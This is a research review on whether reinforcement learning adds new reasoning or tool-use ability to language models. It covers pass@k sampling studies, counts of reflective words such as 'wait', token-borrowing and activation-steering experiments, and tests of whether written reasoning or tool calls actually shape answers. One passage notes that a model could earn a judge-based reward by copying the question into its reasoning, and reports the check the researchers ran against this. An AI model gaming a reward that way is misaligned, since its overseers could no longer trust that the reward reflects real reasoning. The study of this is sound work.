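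They next ran GRPO twice, for 150 steps each time, and changed only that software. Repairing it raised the number of tool calls executed in training from 10 to 16,844. Of 542 programming tasks, the model solved 430 before training, 430 after training with the faulty software and 427 with the repaired version. This test ran the model's code automatically, so it did not measure whether the model had learned to call the tool. A later test that required the model to make its own calls also found no gain. Each version had only one training run.

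Reinforcement learning can lower a model's tool-calling score by changing how many calls it makes per message. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model made one call where BFCL expects two in the same message. Its training environment had allowed only one action per turn. When given another turn, the model made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases.

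Fixing the format of a tool call does not always make the call correct. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), forcing Qwen3-8B to write valid calls raised the share of valid outputs by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5. It made no difference for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid. If the untrained models in *ToolRL* behave similarly, better parsing would recover some of the points they lost, but probably not all.

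In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) addressed the prompt problem by using the same prompt and call format before and after training. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B, on each of three collections of tool calls. When the training and test questions came from the same collection, SFT was best in 15 of 18 cases and GRPO in only two. On xLAM, for example, the 8B model's score rose from 75.3% to 87.7% with SFT and to 84.4% with GRPO. When the questions came from different collections, GRPO was best more often, but its average lead over SFT was less than one point. These results make the 22-point lead in *ToolRL* look exceptional.

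The same function computed both GRPO's reward and the test score, so GRPO could teach the model the format that the function rewarded. Using a shared prompt also does not reveal whether a model's output convention has changed. After GRPO training on ToolACE, the 4B model's score on xLAM fell from 76.6% to 41.4%. More than half of the xLAM training examples contain several calls, compared with 17% in ToolACE. The model may have started writing one call at a time, or it may have become worse at choosing calls. Re-scoring its stored outputs could show which happened.

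None of these studies re-scored the outputs of ToolRL or Tool-N1. Re-scoring would involve extracting every recognizable call, whatever its layout, and then checking the tool and its arguments strictly. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) already works this way. Its software accepts, among other forms, the "Function: X" lines that Qwen2.5-3B writes and the web-address style of Llama 3.2. If training's advantage shrinks under this method, the amount by which it shrinks is format gain. Format gain is still useful in practice, because ordinary software cannot run calls that it fails to parse, but a better parser could provide the same benefit without training.

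### What to ask of a reported gain

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, treat a score as a result of the whole set-up, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the parser. A reader should therefore ask for at least the following before crediting a gain to training:

- **A fair starting score.** The developers should run both models themselves, give the starting model a suitable prompt and enough room to answer, and explain any large gap from official or independent figures.
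- **The scoring program.** They should name it and state how often it finds an answer in the starting model's output. With stored outputs, anyone can apply a second program.
- **The uncertainty.** The report should give the number of questions, samples and training runs, and an interval for the gain itself.
- **A recent test.** At least one benchmark should be newer than the starting model's training data.

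Some developers already provide part of this. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a gain of 17.6 points on a tool-use benchmark (95% interval: 14.3 to 20.9), and for some other tests it accepts an answer anywhere in the response.

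## Repeated-sampling tests of new ability

Even when scoring is fair, accuracy on a single try can rise for two reasons. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the starting model many tries at each problem and checking whether it ever succeeds.

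### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the starting model solves a problem 2% of the time. Its chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 on this problem rises by 58 points, but training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

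Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 64, the estimate of pass@16 is 44%.

A benchmark score averages the chance of solving each problem within $k$ tries, and the model with the higher score can change as $k$ grows. Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. The trained model leads by 54% to 5% with one try, but the starting model leads by 96% to 60% with 64 tries.

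### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in practice. DeepSeek had noticed something similar in *DeepSeekMath*, but only for one instruct model on two mathematics tests. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and gave the trained and starting models the same prompts:

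| Field | Starting models | Training projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base (7B to 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1, on geometry problems |

In all three fields, the trained models led when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew, typically into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

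On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. In a published extract of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, Code-R1 solved one problem that its starting model had not and failed to solve four that its starting model had.

The researchers also followed one GRPO run from Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and another 821 for testing:

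| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the new problems by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Training can therefore improve pass@1 without reducing pass@256. In a comparison of six algorithms, one, Reinforce++, finished with a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on all three problem sets.

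Some of the coverage is lost because the trained model's answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still had higher coverage at large $k$. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, kept more of the variety by taking about 4% of a base model's tokens from its trained version. This combination solved 67.5% of 120 AIME problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

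Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model solved a much larger share of problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of tries, so the test can detect when a model has learned to solve a wider range of problems from a stronger teacher's reasoning.

Other crossings are too small to mean much. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve, partly because Qwen3-14B's pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training. That is a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

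### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Models do not guess uniformly, but the more tries they get, the more likely it is that flawed reasoning will end in the right number at least once.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed problems that were easy to guess, then read each 7B model's reasoning on the hardest remaining AIME 2024 problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear, and the trained model had at least one for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test.

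*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. It proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but replaces $c$ with the number of answers that are correct and also follow from correct, complete reasoning. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. The researchers applied this metric to Qwen2.5-32B and the model that ByteDance trained from it with DAPO, using an 8B DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning several times per answer.

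The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 through 1,024 tries. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the exam is newer than the base model, which could not have memorized its answers. The base model soon found valid solutions too on MATH-500 and another set of contest problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

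Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning reaches the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that invalid reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for valid reasoning and}\quad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for invalid reasoning.}$$

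If a quarter of the answers have valid reasoning ($p_c = 0.25$), and if $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these come to +1.31 and −0.44. Training therefore favours valid reasoning on average, even though it also rewards some correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. But if $p_c$ is zero, there is no valid reasoning to strengthen. The argument is at least as consistent with a model becoming more reliable as with one learning something new.

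The experiment is harder to explain that way, since the base model had 1,024 tries. Its main weakness is the judge, which requires complete reasoning and so may count against a base model that skips steps, even if it has solved the problem. The judge can also wrongly accept lucky answers, and these errors build up over many tries. If 20 answers are right by luck and the judge has a 10% chance of accepting each one, the problem counts as solved 88% of the time. Wen and colleagues checked some hard cases by hand, and the trained model still scored well when every judgment had to be favourable. But they tested only one fully trained model and its base, and the clear lead appeared only on the two AIME exams, of 30 problems each.

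### Longer and more varied training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short or too narrow. The ProRL project (2025) trained a model for much longer and reported that it could then solve some problems that its starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had used a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the project found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Another project, AceReason-Nemotron, reported improvements in pass@k up to 1,024 tries, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench.

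In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruct model Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, and its pass@1 rose by about six points to 9.9%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming test.

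A rise in pass@1024 need not mean that the model has learned a new method, because small changes in how often it uses a rare strategy can decide whether it solves a problem within 1,024 tries. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that shifting probability among existing strategies can either raise or lower coverage. Suppose a model uses the right strategy for a problem once in 2,000 tries, which gives it a 40% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 tries. If training on other problems makes that strategy four times as likely, the chance rises to 87%. If it makes the strategy a quarter as likely, the chance falls to 12%.

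### A task with known training data

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented set of rules for rewriting strings. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The pretraining data contained only single applications of these rules, one after another. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding it for reducing a long string to the correct symbol but not for the steps in between.

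The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. Before GRPO, it solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries per problem. Afterwards, it solved problems in both groups within 16 tries. It did so by writing shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above. No pretraining example contained such a step.

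GRPO training used only three levels of problems, all easier than those in the last two groups. The model could already solve some problems at each level, though only one in sixteen at the hardest. These rare successes gave GRPO something to reinforce, and the shortcuts then worked on harder problems too.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it single steps with SFT. Four groups of 40 circuits each were too long to solve one step at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective groups within 16 tries, while the SFT model rarely solved any within 1,024. On seven of nine test circuits, the GRPO model also correctly used a type of shortcut that it had never needed in training.

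This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure from simpler ones. However, the difficulty came from the length limit, and the starting model already knew the individual rules, so it might have solved many of the same problems with a higher limit.

### Twenty released models

Length limits affect ordinary benchmarks too, because an unfinished answer scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, from 1.5B to 32B, with the models they were trained from. All the starting models already reasoned at length. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and Yang split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

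- **Finishing:** the model reaches an answer within the token limit more often.
- **Reliability:** its finished answers are more often correct.
- **Reach:** it solves problems on which the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the same count in the other direction.

The subtraction in the last part corrects for chance. Either model can miss a problem eight times by chance, so counting only the trained model's new successes would overstate how much it learned.

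At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from models finishing their answers within the limit. When the starting models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems they could already solve in some samples. The gain from solving problems beyond the starting models' reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

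Yang then checked 121 physics problems that only the trained model had answered correctly in the original samples. With 56 more tries, the starting models solved 87 of them. Another 22 no longer favoured the trained model when both models answered again, and in 9 the models' answers differed only in how they were written. That left 3 possible cases of new ability. Yang read another 23 cases without resampling and found 2 more, for a total of 5 out of 144.

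ProRL v2, the later version of ProRL, produced two of those five after 3,000 training steps on data that included science. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, however, its overall physics gain came entirely from finishing more answers. Its reach would be 6.7 points if problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished also counted as unsolved. The shortcuts in the rewriting task would raise the same question of definition, because Yang's method would count a solution as finishing if it now fits within the limit.

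These results are strong evidence that most gains in released reasoning models are in efficiency or reliability. They are weaker evidence about training that starts from an ordinary base model, because most of Yang's starting models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

### Search agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might go further if models could interact with an environment over several turns. *KARL* (2026), which trains a search agent from the open model GLM 4.5 Air, reports evidence for this. On average, the trained agent's best result in two tries was better than the starting model's best in sixteen. But with only sixteen tries, the same pattern could appear without any new ability. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 2% to 20%, the trained agent would solve it within two tries 36% of the time, and the starting model would solve it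 within sixteen tries 28% of the time.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026). They defined PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds when each run may use up to $T$ rounds of search. $T$ matters because an agent sometimes needs the result of one search to write the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it normally has to find the director's name first. More runs with one search each may not make up for the lack of a second search.

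The researchers used three kinds of questions, with 100 test questions of each:

- **Mathematics:** problems from MATH-500, with no search tool.
- **Comparison:** questions that need two separate facts, both of which the agent can search for from the start.
- **Two-step:** questions whose second search depends on the result of the first.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions of the last two kinds, once with SFT on model solutions built from the dataset's annotations and once with GRPO on an exact-match reward. Each search looked through ten paragraphs, two of which held the relevant facts. With 64 tries and up to five rounds of search, the models solved this many questions at least once:

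| Questions | Starting model | SFT | GRPO | Solved only by GRPO | Solved only by starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-step | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns compare GRPO with the starting model. On two-step questions, the GRPO agent was slightly less accurate than the starting model on a single try (33.5% against 36.3%) but more accurate when given about four or more tries. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

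The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. Results differed on six two-step questions, five in favour of GRPO. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time (exact two-sided sign test, p = 0.22). Adding the comparison questions makes the split ten to two and lowers p to 0.04. This is more suggestive, but pooling the two kinds of question after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

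Zhai and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with SFT. On two-step questions, the GRPO agent solved nine that the SFT agent missed, and the SFT agent solved one that the GRPO agent missed (p = 0.02). This is stronger evidence that GRPO was the better training method on these 200 questions. It does not show that GRPO went beyond the starting model, because SFT lost seven questions that the starting model could solve and gained only three.

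Results on the other side also need caution. In Yue and colleagues' AIME comparison, the base model solved four problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed, which gives p = 0.125 on the same test. Their case is stronger than that one result because the crossing recurred across many models and benchmarks.

Other results from Zhai and colleagues show how easily a few questions can switch between solved and unsolved. In mathematics, three switched in each direction, so there was no overall gain. On two-step questions, the GRPO agent solved 80, 78 and 81 with limits of two, three and five rounds. Extra rounds should not make a question unsolvable, so differences of two or three questions can arise without any change in the model. The study also covers only one GRPO run of the main recipe.

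The two-step questions may not have been a strict test of two-step search either. The starting model solved 67 of the 100 at least once when limited to a single search, and 77 when allowed up to five. An agent can sometimes find the answer directly or guess it from the first passage, and the exact-match check accepts a correct guess.

Even a statistically significant lead would not settle whether training created a new ability. If the starting model solved a question 0.1% of the time, it would still fail all 64 tries 94% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the result to GRPO shifting the agent towards strategies it already had, which fits a large increase in a small success rate better than a new ability.

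### What repeated sampling can settle

One valid solution from the starting model is enough to show that it could already solve a problem. Failure is never conclusive, and only sets an upper limit on how often the model succeeds:

| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% limit) | Chance of missing a problem solved 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 94% |
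| 256 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 36% |

A claim that training has added a new ability can be tested only with a finite number of tries, and its truth can change with that number. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited tries any starting model would write every correct answer, at least if the sampling settings did not exclude unlikely tokens. Zhai and colleagues formally define a model's capability by what it can solve with unlimited tries, and under that definition no training could add an ability.

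*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests which problems each model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing. The model trained with its method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved, as well as every problem that either of them did. This is a more precise claim than "new reasoning", but three problems are too few to establish it.

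The right number of tries depends on the question. Someone who has one try and no way to check the answer benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 0.1% to 60%, and may reasonably call that a new ability. A programmer with a good set of tests can run the starting model hundreds of times and keep a program that passes, so the training mostly saves computing. For a researcher asking where the ability came from, even one valid solution from the starting model in 1,024 tries matters.

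The sampling budget also limits training, because GRPO can learn from a group only if it contains at least one success. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, ten groups of 16 rollouts have an 85% chance of containing no successes. Training on easier problems is therefore usually needed first to raise the success rate, as in the rewriting task.

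## Studies of what changes in the model's reasoning

Repeated sampling shows which problems a model can solve, but not what it does differently after training. To study that difference, DeepSeek counted ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count rose five- to seven-fold during R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and treats it as a sign that the model had learned by itself to re-examine its work.

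### Why word counts are weak evidence

The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long text. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, so if the counts are totals per answer, length alone could explain much of the rise. The spike in "wait" also came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length and the answers suddenly got longer.

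DeepSeek's published example is also inconclusive. To solve the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of R1-Zero squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree polynomial. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. In the printed extract, the second attempt repeats the opening steps of the first and breaks off before an answer, so the extract does not show the model finding a mistake. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in the base model too, and they report that more reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

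Models can also improve greatly without writing "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. Prompts had lowered some of the starting scores, but the final scores were high. One 32B model reached 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Of 14 models fine-tuned from similar bases on written reasoning, 13 used "wait" regularly, so it usually seems to come from training data.

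Reinforcement learning can make the word "Wait" more or less common. In OLMo 3, one recipe raised its frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solutions full of "Wait" and then applied GRPO. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word "wait" can still be a sign of an error in the reasoning. The researchers gave OLMo 3 unfinished solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model soon wrote "wait" following 73.7% of the solutions with errors, up from 47.1%. False alarms also increased, with "wait" following 25.4% of the correct solutions, up from 19.9%.

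Using a language model to judge the reasoning, instead of counting words, can also give misleading results. In a sample of 60 sentences from OLMo 3, experts' labels showed genuine revisions becoming more common with training (from 1.3% to 15.9%), while one judge model's labels showed them becoming rarer (from 26.0% to 12.9%). A second judge model's labels agreed with the experts'.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for changes of approach in over a million answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama models, using a judge that had agreed well with people. Such changes occurred in about 6.3% of answers, did not become more common during GRPO training, and usually went with lower accuracy. Models may change approach mostly on hard problems, so the lower accuracy does not show that doing so is harmful. The training was also mild, adding only 4 to 8 points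 in mathematics.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

A stronger test is to alter what a model writes and see whether its accuracy changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained directly from it with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers to each. The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright" and wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

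In the main experiment, both models received the same unfinished answer, and the software compared their most likely next tokens. If these differed, it inserted the trained model's token; otherwise, it sampled one from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model (95% interval 77% to 109%).

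That recovery is less surprising than it sounds. If the base model had always written its top choice where the two agreed, the result would have been exactly what the trained model writes when it always takes its own top choice. Four percent is also about 250 tokens in an average answer. The more useful findings are how rarely the models disagree and what happens when only some of the changes are made:

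| Change to the base model's answers | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00 |
| Force "Wait" at certain points after formulas | 4.48 |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23 |
| Begin with "Alright", then take the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74 |
| Take the trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44 |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.32 |

A single opening word recovers 35% of the gain, so part of what training added works much like a better prompt. Later token choices add another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). Most of that depends on which token the trained model chooses, since using the base model's top choice at the same places adds only 1.5 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

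Zhang and colleagues then examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of 9,099 borrowed choices that changed the text, about three-quarters altered ordinary wording and only 2% introduced words such as "Alright" or "Wait". These rare words can still matter, as in one answer where a borrowed "Wait" came just after a total of 809 and was followed by a check for double-counting. The researchers did not test borrowing only the reflective words or only the others.

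Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the base model worse. Under one rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word almost as often. The rules inserted the word whether or not there was anything to check, so the experiment shows that extra reflective words are not enough, but provides little evidence about well-placed ones.

Another experiment tested whether training merely makes the model's likely answers more likely. Power sampling imitates this effect without training by drawing whole answers with probability proportional to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500, it added 2 to 4 points for three base models, but the trained models scored about 10 points higher than that. On AIME, it produced no consistent gain. These results count against the simplest version of elicitation, in which training only sharpens the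 model's existing distribution. However, power sampling only approximates the sharpened distribution, and it raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%.

Borrowing tokens also recovered 89% of the gain for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. The tests of "Alright" and "Wait" cover only the 4B model.

### Learning when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model already has the skills it needs and training mainly changes when it uses them. To do this, they intervened on the model's internal activations instead of its text.

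The researchers first used patterns in the trained model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they then found a direction in which shifting the base model's activations made its next token more like the trained model's. In the test, the base model wrote the answer, but whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, software identified the kind of step from the trained model's activations and shifted the base model's activations in the matching direction.

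For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 bases, this method closed about 76% of the gap between base and trained model, averaged over three mathematics tests. It intervened on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it closed about 8% of the gap. (The abstract gives 11%, which matches the average over only two of the tests.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

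The controls support part of this. Pushing in random directions made two of the models perform worse than their base models, and choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. So the choice of step matters, and a general disturbance does not help.

The 76% average is less reliable. It includes two very small models that were easy to match, and on the two harder tests the 7B and 32B models recovered only 49% to 60%. Some of the gap may also come from the prompt. On grade-school problems, pushing the untrained Qwen2.5-32B along the directions raised its score from 69.5% to 95.5%, but the same untrained model scored 92.9% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, so a better prompt might have closed most of that gap without pushing. The researchers also found the directions by training them to predict the trained model's tokens, so a direction that works need not be a skill the base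 model already used. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models could also reflect a limit of the method.

Both studies found that a base model can recover much of the gain with help at a small share of positions. Venhoff and colleagues emphasize the timing of that help, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, knowing where the models disagreed helped little without the trained model's choice of token. "When" therefore has to cover both where to take a step and which step to take.

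### Whether the written reasoning matters

A reward for the final answer does not require the model to use its written reasoning or to write reasoning that others can follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models do either.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off early and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens. Then

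$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the start and stays there, CIR is 0 and the reasoning has changed nothing. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 during the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

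For the second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the stated answer and give the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of generated puzzle with rule-based scoring. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had practically settled on its answer before reasoning. On a task that involves rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, its answers became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry problems, however, it wrote out calculations that a reader could check and used them to reach its answer.

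The researchers then trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this did about 5 points better on average than training with reasoning. On the others, training with reasoning did 18 points better. This confirms that the low scores identify tasks that did not need reasoning. It also fits the tool-call and screen-clicking results, in which longer reasoning did not help or the model did as well without any.

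These results are compatible with the AIME experiments. A small model can learn to rotate a grid without intermediate steps, but it can rarely solve a competition problem that way. Reasoning learned in mathematics may therefore have no effect in fields where each answer is a single short decision.

The researchers propose either a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning or an extra reward. They tested fine-tuning on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been near zero, using reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, SR ended near 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy improved. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

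The SR reward depends on another model's answers, so it lacks the main safeguard of rule-based rewards. A model could earn the reward by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. CIR needs no outside judge, but the model must be rerun at several cut-off points for every rollout.

### Whether the tools matter

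A tool call can also contribute nothing to the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent that must say what material a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes a program that reloads the photograph without cropping or enlarging it, and then answers. A model with no tools answers the same question correctly on its first try.

Guo and colleagues studied two such agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to edit images and calculate. They ran each as released and again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a text-only model on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with the tool calls removed. Across 15 benchmarks, DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools on six and without them on nine. Thyme scored higher with tools on nine, but mostly by less than a point.

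Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by the same agent without tools or by the text-only model. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. This comparison is generous to the side without tools, which gets two chances at each problem. A fairer one takes the questions on which an agent called a tool and compares its answers with its own answers when code was forbidden:

| Result | DeepEyesV2 (%) | Thyme (%) |
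|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong both times | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

Tools fixed about as many answers as they spoiled. One exception is Thyme on mathematics. Among the 123 questions where it used tools, they fixed 22.0% of the answers (about 27) and spoiled 3.3% (about 4). These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of its tool calls were useful.

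The researchers also kept the tool calls but blanked out the results. DeepEyesV2's scores often barely changed, falling from 88.1% to 87.1% on questions about charts, though one mathematics score fell by four points. Writing the code may itself help the model reason, much as Qwen2.5-Math benefited from writing Python it could not run.

This is good evidence that a model can call a tool and answer correctly without the tool having helped. Further tests are needed to tell whether the same is true of search engines, because the photograph is already in the model's input, whereas a search can return a fact that the model never learned.

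### How an agent's habits change

In *OPENFORGE RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on a stronger model's successful attempts at everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating support tickets. They then trained it with GRPO on 343 tasks and examined 100 attempts from each version.

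Calls to the shell, a general-purpose command line, fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls as the agent turned to tools made for the job. In successful attempts, they fell from 13.2% to 5.6%. The agent also read back its changes more often, and more often used every service a task required. Error recovery, the share of attempts that succeed despite a failed command, improved but remained the weakest of the five abilities measured.

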